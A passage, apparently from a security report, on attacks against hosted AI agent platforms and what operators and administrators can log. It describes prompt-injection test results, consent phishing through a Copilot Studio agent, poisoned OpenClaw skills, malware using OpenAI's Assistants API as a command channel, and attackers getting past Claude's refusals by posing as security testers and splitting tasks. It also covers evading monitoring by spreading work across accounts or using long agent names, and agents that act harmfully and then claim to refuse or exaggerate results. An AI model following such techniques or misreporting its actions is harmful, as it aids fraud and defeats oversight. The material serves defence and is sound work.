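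The percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in daily use. Chen and colleagues refined each attack over as many as ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and kept only high-quality attacks that had worked. They then replayed these unchanged against the other agents. Selecting successful attacks raises the rates, especially for agents similar to the stand-in, but replaying them unchanged lowers the rates because a real attacker could adapt to the target. When the testers simply asked for the same harmful results, almost every agent refused.

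Office work is also more vulnerable than the averages indicate. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall success rate for indirect attacks, yet 42.4% of them succeeded in office workflows and 32.4% in customer-record tasks. People mostly build agents for these jobs on the platforms described here.

The success rate also depended on where the attacker hid the instructions. With Google's framework, 83.3% of attacks through a skill succeeded, compared with 63.4% through a tool's description and 26.7% through data such as emails and web pages. Most of the other combinations showed the same pattern with smaller differences. One likely reason is that the model treats skills and tool descriptions as part of its own set-up. An author may therefore take a bigger risk by adding a stranger's tool than by letting the agent read a stranger's email.

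Chen and colleagues also noticed that agents on the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused. They suspect that these frameworks send several tool calls in a batch, so the model can't reconsider between them. Anyone who reviews only the agent's replies would see a refusal and might conclude that the agent had done nothing harmful.

### How well the defences held

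Wu and colleagues tested the easiest defence by rebuilding some of the GPTs from the information they had extracted and adding protective text to the instructions. In one passage, they told the GPT never to reveal its instructions and described some common tricks. In another, they told it to check the purpose of each tool call and to ignore commands in files and outside sources.

The text made the attacks much less successful. Before the change, the most effective attack extracted the instructions from 96.3% of the copies, and afterwards no attack extracted them from any copy. Requests for details of tools and files had always worked, but after the change they succeeded 7.4% of the time through the chat and 22.2% through another program. Tool misuse fell to between 0% and 18.8%, depending on the tool and the route.

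These results are close to the best case for the defense. The testers repeated their earlier attacks without adapting them to the new text, and some of those attacks were kinds the text described. They also did not establish whether the protected copies refused more legitimate requests. Even under these conditions, some attacks worked. That may be tolerable for a writing assistant, but a supplier who wants to redirect a payment can send the clerk's agent a differently worded invoice every week.

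Chen and colleagues likewise found that protective instructions in Claude Code and OpenClaw reduced successful attacks but didn't stop sophisticated ones. They argue that the software around the model matters more for most agents. With GPT-5.2, moving from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut successful direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6% and indirect ones from 46.7% to 35.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 2 percentage points. The two frameworks differ in many ways, though, so the comparison doesn't show which feature helped.

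Their own table also contains evidence that the model matters. Within OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 35.6% to 17.7%. This was a larger drop than changing the framework produced, although changing the framework had the larger effect on direct attacks. An operator has good reason to improve both.

All the models in these two studies have successors, and some later results are much better, such as those from the Trajectory Labs test that Willison discussed. But products in everyday use still leak data. On December 3, 2026, a year after EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email and no click. Microsoft's engineers build that assistant, so an analyst who puts an agent together in an afternoon is unlikely to do better with a few careful sentences.

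### Who could have prevented each failure

| Failure | Author | Tenant administrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger | Could avoid the link or notice the new agent | Could restrict who builds agents and where they send email | Could require confirmation and keep approval settings out of the builder's reach |
| Dialogflow import | Could do nothing | Could give fewer people the roles that the attack needed | Could check the importer's authority |
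| Tenable's travel agent | Could choose narrower tools and keep card numbers out of the list | Could block general-purpose update tools for agents that face customers | Could supply tools that use the customer's login |
| SalesBleed | Could restrict the agent's search to the lead it is processing | Could narrow the records open to the agent | Could block the DNS route |
| Leaked instructions and files | Could leave secrets out of them | Could set a rule against secrets and check for them | Could reduce leaks through training and filters |

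Only the operator could have fully prevented the first two failures, because its own software lacked the necessary checks. The administrator's measures would have made them less likely or less damaging. For example, a limit on outgoing email would have stopped AgentForger's agent from mailing its results to an outside address, but not from sending phishing messages to colleagues.

Tenable's travel agent is the opposite case. Its tools worked as designed, so Microsoft had no bug to patch, and the author could have prevented the leak most directly. But the author needed to realise that a tool for fetching one item can fetch every item in turn. Even Tenable's researchers say they had expected the tool to return only one. An operator could prevent this mistake by making a tool tied to the customer's login the default, and by asking authors for a reason before connecting a general tool to a public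 agent.

Any of the three could have reduced the loss in SalesBleed. An agent does not need to search other customers' deals to summarise a new lead. An author might still allow it, because a broad search tool also lets colleagues ask the agent useful questions. The administrator is better placed to object, because they are responsible for the whole database.

The clerk's instruction "if the invoice matches the order, draft a payment" is a written rule too. The accounting system could enforce it by rejecting any draft without a matching order and by taking the bank account from the supplier's file, whatever the agent requests. The clerk can't set this up in the agent builder. Whoever runs the accounting system has to do it, and that person may not know the agent exists.

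## Agents built to do harm

A fraudster can sign up as a customer, write instructions, connect tools and publish an agent, just as the clerk did. The platform will run the agent as designed, so the fraudster doesn't need to find a flaw in it. Eykholt and colleagues described this as trivially easy on the agent-design platform they tested.

### What the attacker gains

Criminals can run agents on their own machines, but a hosted platform offers things that are hard to get elsewhere, such as a web address that people trust. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) describes a campaign in which people who searched for ChatGPT clicked a Google ad and arrived at a genuine chatgpt.com page. A notice there claimed that the web version was down and offered a desktop app, which was malware. The attackers had made the notice with ChatGPT's ordinary feature for sharing conversations.

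The platform also supplies computing power, which costs the attacker little or nothing with a trial licence or a stolen API key (the string that identifies a paying customer's program). Connections that a victim has authorised keep working while the attacker is away, as AgentForger's schedules did. The traffic also looks ordinary. A company whose staff use ChatGPT all day can't easily block OpenAI's addresses, and its security team has little reason to investigate one more request to them.

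### Deceiving the people who use an agent

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how a Copilot Studio agent can be used to trick people into giving up access to their accounts. The attack builds on consent phishing, an older technique in which someone accepts the permissions listed on a consent page and the attacker's app gets a token for their Microsoft account. Connectors get tokens in much the same way.

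1. The attacker builds an agent, in their own tenant if they like, and publishes it on Copilot Studio's demo website. Its address begins with copilotstudio.microsoft.com.
2. The victim follows a link to the agent. The page resembles Microsoft's own Copilot and has a "Login" button.
3. The button opens Microsoft's real consent page for the attacker's app, and the victim accepts.
4. A Microsoft validation service shows the victim a number to type into the chat. This is a normal part of signing in to a Copilot Studio agent.
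5. The agent receives the token. An extra step that the attacker has added to the agent's sign-in procedure sends a copy to the attacker's server.

The fifth step did not require exploiting a flaw, since Copilot Studio lets makers edit the built-in sign-in procedure. This step also leaves no trace on the victim's network, because the token goes directly from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's. The attacker could instead have the agent itself use the token and send out only the results.

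The damage depends on what the victim is allowed to approve. From July 2025, Microsoft's default policy stopped ordinary employees from giving an app access to SharePoint and OneDrive files. They could still let an app registered inside their own company read and send their email, so an attacker who already controlled one employee's account could use it to trick a colleague into granting that access. Administrators who manage applications were a better target because they could approve almost any request from any company's app. Microsoft announced a stricter default for late October 2025 that would let ordinary employees approve only the OneNote permission among those Datadog Security Labs had listed. The new default didn't change what administrators could approve.

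Datadog Security Labs published the Copilot Studio phishing method as a demonstration and named no victims, although SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls it a campaign. SC Media also reports that Microsoft confirmed it plans to address the method.

A victim's company could notice such an attack from its audit log, which records when a user consents to an app. Datadog Security Labs also advises watching for new agents from unexpected people and for changes to an agent's sign-in procedure. The company can see those two signs only if the attacker builds the agent in the company's own tenant. If the attacker uses a separate tenant, the signs appear in that tenant's logs, which only the attacker and Microsoft can see. A company's own logs may also have gaps. In a follow-up, Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to Copilot Studio agents did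 not produce the expected log entries, and that logging was still unreliable for two of the four kinds of event it had reported to Microsoft.

### Spreading bad components

An attacker can reach many agents at once by publishing a component that other authors install. Attackers did this in early 2026 on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack* dates the first malicious uploads to January 27.

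The security company Koi noticed the malicious skills within a week. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed new skills. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which the agent narrates, the agent asked Yomtov who was checking the skills, and he agreed that this was worth investigating. Their audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

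Most of these skills came with professional-looking documentation and a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. That program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it arrived in a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners can't open. The campaign's skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 with names similar to ClawHub's, meant to catch people who mistyped it. Another 17 were advertised as connecting agents to Gmail and other Google office software.

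A few skills outside the main campaign were harder to spot. Two contained hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market, with one line in the middle that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A supposed weather tool copied the file where OpenClaw stored its credentials.

Counts of the malicious skills vary. VPN Central gives a higher total than Koi, and Unit 42 cites an early estimate by Bitdefender, another security company.

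| Period in 2026 | Skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | Counted or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's first few weeks | Not given | About 17% of those analysed | Bitdefender |
| February 1–2 | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Koi |
| By February 5 | Not given | 1,184, from 12 accounts | VPN Central |
| By February 16 | More than 10,700 | 824 (just under 8%) | Koi |

The figures for early February are hard to reconcile, and the sources may define a single skill differently. VPN Central attributes 677 of the 1,184 skills to one account. If that is right, a simple limit on how many skills a new publisher could upload would have slowed the attack considerably.

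OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills on February 2 or 3. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported on February 9 that the skill registry, ClawHub, was also sending skills to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal first checks whether it already knows the package. If it doesn't, a language model reads all the files and summarises what the code does, regardless of its description. VirusTotal (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this. ClawHub approves skills that the model judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans all skills daily.

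OpenClaw warned that scanning would miss some attacks, such as a skill that tells an agent in plain language to do something harmful. Unit 42 later checked how well the scanning worked and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May.

- Two posed as assistants for stock traders and used the same fake prerequisite as the original campaign. ClawHub's automatic check had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
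- One followed its malicious command with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.
- One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers and sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell once outsiders had mistaken the agents' activity for real demand.

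OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. ClawHub announced on June 1 that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

The financial adviser shows a limit of scanning packages, however often the registry repeats the scan. Each time someone used the skill, it downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the files on ClawHub.

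OpenClaw skills have broad access to the computer they run on, so the password-stealing skills could take more than they could from a hosted sandbox. The two financial schemes would carry over to a hosted platform more easily because they needed only an agent that followed the skill's instructions and, for the token scheme, had money to spend. They contained nothing that a virus scanner would recognise, so to catch them a reviewer would have had to ask who profited from the advice.

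### Hiding a command channel

Malware inside a company needs a way to receive orders, but contacting an unfamiliar server may set off the company's network monitoring. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware, found in a real break-in, that avoided this by collecting its orders through OpenAI.

The attackers used the Assistants API, a service that let developers define agents and store messages for them. OpenAI had already scheduled it for retirement in August 2026. The malware carried the API key for an account that the attackers could also use. To send a command, they stored it in the account as an encrypted message and created an assistant whose description field contained the word "Payload". The instructions field, which normally explains the agent's job, held the location of the message. The malware checked the list of assistants, fetched the message, deleted it along with the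 assistant, and ran the command. It then stored the encrypted output as a new message and created another assistant marked "Result".

The attackers used agent definitions to label storage slots and never ran a model, so an operator that checked only prompts and model replies for forbidden requests would have had nothing to check.

Neither OpenAI nor the victim's network monitoring is known to have detected the channel. Microsoft's incident responders discovered it in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been in the victim's network for several months. After finding programming tools that loaded tampered components, they searched for others and found the malware. Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI, which disabled one API key and the account behind it. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and hadn't used any models.

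The account created assistants, never ran them and soon deleted some of them. An operator could look for this unusual pattern without decrypting the account's messages, although an honest developer's test account might look similar. Customers can check their own computers with a search published by Microsoft, which lists the programs that contact OpenAI and how many days each one did so. A web browser on that list is normal, but a little-used programming utility that connects every day is worth investigating.

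### Running an intrusion

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

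The attackers' own software ran many copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary security-testing tools through MCP servers. People chose the targets and approved each major step, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person reviewed its work for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

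Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. Their software also gave each copy of Claude only a small technical task.

Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". At the attack's peak, the group sent several requests per second, which also convinced Anthropic that the agents were working largely by themselves. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities. It gives no start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown. Almost everything public about the case comes from Anthropic. The entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, gives much the same account.

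This way of working spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes spies, criminals and lone activists using similar methods. One group, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its members probably lived in the Chinese city of Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They had a lead agent divide the work of exploring a network among many subagents working in parallel. They saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that the agents could resume their work. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and collected public material, including US military contract notices. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but doesn't explain what first gave the group away or how long it had been active.

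Other attackers used stolen API keys, so they had no accounts of their own for the operator to ban. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. In such cases the operator has to cancel the key, which also interrupts service for the customer it was stolen from.

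Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated checks or its own investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The figure can't show how many attackers escaped notice. Anthropic's analysis of these accounts suggests that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate agents rather than by their technical skill.

### Why a divided job looks harmless

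Suppose a criminal wants a wholesaler to pay a packaging firm's invoices into the wrong bank account. One agent collects the names of the wholesaler's accounts staff from public web pages. Another produces an invoice template, and a third drafts a polite letter announcing new bank details. Sales teams, designers and finance departments ask for help with these tasks every day. A model that would refuse to carry out the whole fraud has no good reason to refuse to write the letter, because only the criminal knows what it is for.

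An operator who reviews accounts faces the same problem. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. The attack consists of four tasks, and about 20,000 honest accounts (2%) also perform each one. An investigator who picks one of these tasks and reviews every account that performs it will find about 200 honest customers for each attacker.

Looking for all four tasks in one account works much better. Some honest customers also do all four, so more of them match than the 0.16 accounts expected if the tasks were unrelated (0.02⁴ × 1,000,000). For network attacks, these customers are professional security testers, which is why GTG-1002 pretended to be a security testing company. If the platform has 500 of them, the investigator gets a list of 600 accounts, short enough to review by hand, and one in six belongs to an attacker. But if each attacker spreads the four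 tasks over four accounts, none of those accounts performs them all, and the investigator again has to find one attacker among every 200 honest customers.

How much of an operation the operator can see therefore depends on how the attacker divides the work. If the attacker uses subagents under one account, the operator can see all of the work, even though no single agent handles all of it. If the attacker uses several accounts or stolen keys, the operator first has to work out which accounts belong together. When the attacker uses several companies' models, as GTG-50029 did to vet findings, no company can see the whole operation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the part of an operation that uses Claude. Similarly, a check that examines one session at a time covers only part of an operation spread over days.

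An attacker who divides a job among several agents must also pass each agent's results to the next. That tends to leave a pattern, such as the same target's name in several places or a steady pace that no person could keep up. The volume and persistence of GTG-1002's tasks looked suspicious, even though each task looked legitimate on its own.

On a platform that hosts the whole agent, the operator's machines pass messages between agents and store the schedules, so the operator can see more of this pattern. An attacker can avoid this by running the coordinating software elsewhere and sending the platform only isolated tasks. GTG-1002 did much the same, using its own software to track the campaign's progress and combine results from many sessions.

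## What each party can see of an agent's behaviour

An operator that hosts a whole agent can recognise an attack split into pieces only if its systems recorded those pieces. For a harmful run to be caught, software must record the event, someone must keep the record, the investigator must be allowed to read it, and somebody must read it in time to act.

Software must record an agent's behaviour before anyone can keep, read or act on the record, but even then the record may be deleted, restricted or delayed. Copilot Studio saves the text of conversations, but Microsoft lets customers set its retention to zero days. Where the text survives, only some staff can open it. Pluto Security found that a role often given to platform developers could read screenshots of agents' browser sessions but not the transcripts, which reached the database about 30 minutes after each session ended.

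### Seven layers of a run

The table covers platforms where the operator runs the agent's loop, such as Workspace Agents and Copilot Studio. It lists what each party could see, either because the data passes through its systems or because the product shows it to that party, before contracts and privacy settings restrict access.

| Layer | Operator | Tenant administrator | Author | Invoker | Model provider |
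|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent definition and its changes | Everything stored on the platform | Configuration and change log, on some plans | Own agent and its earlier versions | Usually the name and description | Instructions and tool descriptions, sent with each request |
| Prompts and model outputs | Everything that passes through the loop | The text, or an identifier that leads to it | Own test runs; other people's runs on some products | Own conversation | Everything sent to its model and returned |
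| Tool calls | Tool, values and time | Tool and time; values on some products | An activity view on some products | Approval requests and steps displayed in the chat | The model's request, but not whether the tool ran |
| Tool results | The full reply | Often a shortened or redacted copy | Varies | Whatever the agent repeats | Whatever the loop sends back to the model |
| Code and system calls in the sandbox | The code; system calls only with extra tracing | Little by default | The code's output | Usually nothing | Code the model wrote, but not what it did |
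| Egress | Destinations and amounts of data | Only traffic through the company's own network | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Effects in outside services | The service's reply | The service's own log, if the company has access | Records the author may open | Records the invoker may open | Whatever the loop reports |

The operator's column shows the most an operator could see, because companies publish far more about the logs they give customers than about the logs they keep for themselves. For example, the AI Agent Index found documentation of action traces for OpenAI's Agent Builder, but nothing specific on usage monitoring beyond the general developer dashboards.

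### Changes to the agent

Copilot Studio sends an event to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, when someone creates, publishes, shares or deletes an agent, edits one of its components or changes how its users sign in. Microsoft collects these events by default, except for tenants under the US government's FedRAMP programme.

OpenAI says its Compliance API gives administrators the full configuration of every Workspace Agent, a log of every change and a trace of every run. According to documentation from Elastic, which sells log-search software, the log entry for publishing an agent can include its connectors, the actions each connector allows and the approval setting. Such an entry could have exposed AgentForger, because it would have named an employee who had just published an agent with approvals set to "never". The log also records new triggers. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in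 the log within 30 minutes, by which time an agent that runs every five minutes could have run six times.

These logs are available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Customers on the Business plan can build agents but can't access the logs.

On AgentCore, the customer's own code repository holds the best history of an agent's instructions. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records changes to the infrastructure, including the gateways that link agents to tools. The sample entry for a new gateway in AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* includes the gateway's role and address but masks its name and description.

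Authors can't always see their own agent's full definition. On Copilot Studio, a colleague who helps edit an agent can add a subagent to it. Pluto Security found that the agent's other authors couldn't read the subagent's instructions if they had only the default role, even though the main agent could pass the subagent's output to users.

### Conversations and tool calls

Copilot Studio splits the record of a conversation between three places. The audit event in Purview includes the time, the user, the agent and a transcript number, but not the text. A separate Purview tool tries to fetch the text for compliance staff. The transcript is stored in Dataverse, the database behind Copilot Studio. When an agent operates a web browser, Dataverse also stores screenshots; a two-minute test by Pluto Security produced eight. In another test, the agent's chat message included a password in plain text,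 although the password appeared as dots on the screen.

The third record is the most useful for security staff. Copilot Studio automatically sends Agent 365 the user's message, each tool's name, the values passed to it, its result and the agent's reply. Staff can search for tool calls, model calls and MCP activity in Defender, as Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* explains, though the messages sent to the agent weren't yet searchable there. Microsoft shortens long values and redacts sensitive data. The record omits sessions without a sign-in, agents that serve several tenants, and agents with names longer than 42 characters. A malicious author could therefore keep an agent out of the record by giving it a long name.

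OpenAI's log for Workspace Agents records the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, and the action name and status of each connector call. Elastic's list of fields for these entries includes none for the values the agent passed or the data it got back. The list does include the path of any memory file the agent reads or changes, but not the file's text, so a false note planted in memory would appear only as a routine write. A separate app log, which the security vendor Enkrypt AI also describes, records requests to connected apps and the results returned. Neither company's documentation makes clear whether that log covers scheduled runs.

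AgentCore records the least by default. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics (numerical measurements) for agents, gateways and built-in tools. To get traces, the customer has to change an account setting and add a tracing library to the agent's code, as described in AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*. A July 2026 update made the results easier to use by putting each agent's traces, prompts and logs in one place, whereas traces had previously gone to a log shared by the whole account (Jinno, 2026, *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*).

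CloudTrail can also record each tool call that goes through a gateway, but customers must switch this on and pay extra. AWS's sample entry, for a tool that lists the tables in a database, names the tool but replaces its inputs and result with "REDACTED", presumably to keep customers' data out of the audit log. An investigator can therefore tell that the agent called the tool, but not what it asked for.

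### A shared format for traces

Copilot Studio and AgentCore both use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. OpenAI's logs for Workspace Agents use their own field names. An OpenTelemetry trace is a tree of spans. Each span describes one operation and contains a name, a start time, an end time, a list of attributes and the identifier of the span that caused it. In Microsoft's example, a user asks a Copilot Studio agent about the weather in Seattle. The first span covers the whole request. The spans for the weather tool and the agent's answer both contain the first span's identifier, so software can reconstruct the run even if the entries arrive out of order.

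OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard attribute names, such as *gen_ai.tool.name*. Without shared names, a company would have to rewrite each detection rule for every platform it used.

The field names are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider and the addition of MCP. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools not to switch versions by default, so old and new names will both be in use for some time. Microsoft's documentation already has two names for the values passed to a tool, *gen_ai.tool.arguments* in its Copilot Studio example and *gen_ai.tool.call.arguments* in its field list for Agent 365. A rule that searches for only one name could miss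 a payment without producing an error.

A trace can also follow the conventions and contain no message text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording the messages sent to a model opt-in for developers. That is a sensible default for a debugging tool, since prompts often contain personal data, but it can leave an investigator without the messages they need.

TinyFish also points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. This gap matters for a confused deputy such as the clerk's shared agent, where the question is whose rights the agent used and on whose behalf.

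Platforms can fill this gap by adding their own log fields, and OpenAI has partly done so. According to Elastic, OpenAI logs the user who links an app and an identifier for that connection. The agents log has fields for the connection and for whoever started the run. An administrator could combine these records to find every run in which one person's request went through another person's account. In the wholesaler's case, that search should find the run in which the warehouse colleague got a payment drafted through the clerk's login.

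### Inside the sandbox

A platform's trace records running a script as one tool call. The trace may contain the script and its output, but not the files the script opened or the programs it started. AWS provides no logs for AgentCore's built-in tools by default. Customers can have their code write its own logs, but an attacker has no reason to do this. Dialogflow CX also lacked records at this level, which hid the overwritten file, and IBM's testers found agent steps that nobody had logged.

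System-level tracing gets this information from the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool built on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. These programs can report each new process, opened file or network connection without any change to the agent's code. AgentSight also captures the traffic between the agent and its model and matches it to these system events, so an investigator can connect a model's reply to the commands that followed it. In its evaluation, the tool detected prompt injection, agents stuck in reasoning loops and bottlenecks between agents. It slowed the system by less than 3%, not counting the work of reviewing the records.

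This would be harder on a hosting platform than on a single computer. Every microVM has its own kernel, so the operator would need a tracer inside each one, where hostile code with administrator rights might be able to stop it. If the loop runs on a different machine from the sandbox, the operator also has to give both records the same run identifier to match them.

Egress is easier to record reliably because the operator can record it from outside the sandbox, where the code cannot interfere. Most of the traffic is encrypted, however, so the record typically shows the destination and the amount of data but not the content.

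### One planted email, layer by layer

Suppose an attacker has broken into the packaging firm's mailbox. The firm has just sent the wholesaler its usual invoice for £1,840. At 6:40 am the attacker sends a second email from the same address, with a paragraph telling whoever handles the invoice to pay it into a new bank account. The clerk's agent starts at 7:00 am, and the model follows the instruction.

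| Layer | What the record would contain | Does it look wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | A message from the supplier's usual address | No |
| Agent definition | No change since the clerk's last edit | No |
| Start of the run | Started by the schedule at 7:00 | No |
| Mail search: call | A request for messages since yesterday, as on every morning | No |
| Mail search: result | The invoice and the planted paragraph | Yes, if someone reads the text |
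| Sandbox | A short script adds up 46 items and prints 1,840 | No |
| Order lookup | The amounts match and the goods have arrived | No |
| Draft payment: call | £1,840 to an account ending in 7702 | Yes, if software compares it with the supplier's file, which has 3318 |
| Egress | Connections to the usual three services | No |
| Accounting system | A draft to the account ending in 7702, under the clerk's name | Yes, by the same comparison |
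| Agent's summary | "Drafted £1,840 for the packaging firm" | No |

The attack first appears in the mail search result. A person or another model has to judge the meaning of a paragraph to recognise it there, and the paragraph could be genuine because suppliers do sometimes change banks. The request for the draft payment is the first record that simple software can identify as wrong, because the software only has to compare two account numbers.

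That account number is the detail most likely to be missing from the platform's logs. The agent used the same tools in the same order as on any other morning, so a log of tool names and statuses would look normal. OpenAI's agents log and AWS's sample CloudTrail entry contain little more than that about each call. Microsoft's telemetry includes the values passed to tools, but it redacts sensitive data, which may well include bank details. The accounting system has both numbers, so it is the best place for the check.

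If the run ends at 7:03, a Copilot Studio transcript should be in the database by about 7:35. The clerk doesn't release the money until nine, so timing isn't the main difficulty here.

### The model's own explanation

Copilot Studio transcripts also include the reasoning that the planning model writes before each step. An investigator might find a line such as "the supplier has new bank details, so I will use those", which would explain the payment. Pluto Security found similarly useful lines in its tests, including one where the model wrote "This is a clear prompt injection attack" and listed what the attacker wanted.

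Such text is still weak evidence of what the agent did, because the model generates it from input that an attacker may have written, and the platform doesn't check it against the model's actions. In another of Pluto Security's transcripts, the model justified its choice of a tool by repeating the tool's description. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company has partly written the explanation.

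The recorded reasoning can also be incomplete. Pluto Security identified two defences against prompt injection in Copilot Studio. One reacted to obvious injected instructions, warned the user and left its reasoning in the transcript. The other treated suspicious content as less trustworthy without recording this, and the user got a vague answer about being unable to find verified information. An attack may therefore have occurred even if the transcript contains no sign of it. On Agent 365, the reasoning field is optional.

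Agents' statements have proved unreliable in other cases too. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested carried out a harmful action and then said they wouldn't do it, and Claude gave the GTG-1002 attackers passwords that didn't work. An investigator should use the tool calls and the outside services' logs to establish what happened, and treat the agent's reasoning as a clue to why it happened.

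### Gaps in the audit logs

Platform logs sometimes lack events that the vendor's documentation lists. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes missing entries that Datadog found during its phishing research. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings one at a time, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events. Four kinds of change left no entry: publishing an agent, sharing it, changing its sign-in settings, and changing its connection to Application Insights, a monitoring service that can store the agent's conversations.

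Together, these gaps could have hidden a data theft from start to finish. Someone with edit rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off Application Insights, published the agent and then questioned it from outside as an anonymous user. Purview wouldn't have recorded the conversation either, because it logs interactions only for users who have signed in.

| Gap | When | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
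| Copilot Studio didn't log publishing or sharing | At least August 29 to September 25, 2025 | Yes, by October 5, 2025 |
| Copilot Studio didn't log changes to sign-in or Application Insights settings | Same period | Fixed by October 5, but unreliable again in November and still so in March 2026 |
| Purview didn't log administrators' actions on agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | Until late 2025 | Yes, through a new feature |
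| Purview lists only some of the agents that people create | Undated support article | Microsoft suggests looking up the creator in Power Apps |
| Agent 365 omits anonymous sessions, multi-tenant agents and agents with long names | Current documentation | No, Microsoft lists these as exclusions |
| CloudTrail omits AgentCore tool calls by default | Current documentation | Customers can turn logging on, but the content stays hidden |

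The second row is the most worrying because its two changes would have exposed the agent and switched off the record of its conversations. They stopped appearing reliably in the log within a month of Datadog Security Labs confirming the fix. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce the problem. A customer can run the same test on any platform in a day or two, and should repeat it from time to time because logging can fail again after a fix.

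For a list of agents, Defender may serve better than Purview, since Microsoft states that it detects every custom agent built in Copilot Studio.

### When part of the agent runs elsewhere

The operator sees much less when the agent's loop runs on the customer's machines and only the model calls reach the provider. The provider still receives every prompt. It can see the model's request for a draft payment and, on the next turn, the result the customer's software reports. But it can't tell whether that report is true, what else the software did in between, or where the agent sent data. It also may not know that a schedule started the run.

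The customer's administrator also loses sight of the agent. Enkrypt AI notes that applications built on OpenAI's API don't appear in the ChatGPT compliance logs. AWS accepts traces from agents hosted elsewhere, but the customer has to install and configure the tracing library. Microsoft requires developers to add a component to agents they have coded themselves. What Agent 365 receives from other companies' agents depends on what their developers choose to send. These arrangements help when an honest developer's agent goes wrong, but a malicious developer can leave out the incriminating steps.

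A third party's tool server creates a smaller blind spot. Suppose the clerk connects an MCP server that checks supplier addresses. The platform can record each request and reply, but those records won't show whether the server's owner also keeps a copy of every supplier's details.

Pluto Security found that when Copilot Studio connects to an MCP server, it sends the agent's name and identifiers, the licence type and the channel in use, all of which the server's owner can see. The channel shows whether the agent is in its maker's test chat or in live use, so a hostile server could appear harmless until the agent went live. Copilot Studio also fetches the server's tool descriptions again for every chat session. The owner can therefore rewrite text that steers the model without anyone editing the agent, and the agent's change log presumably has no entry for the rewrite.

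### Many people behind one account

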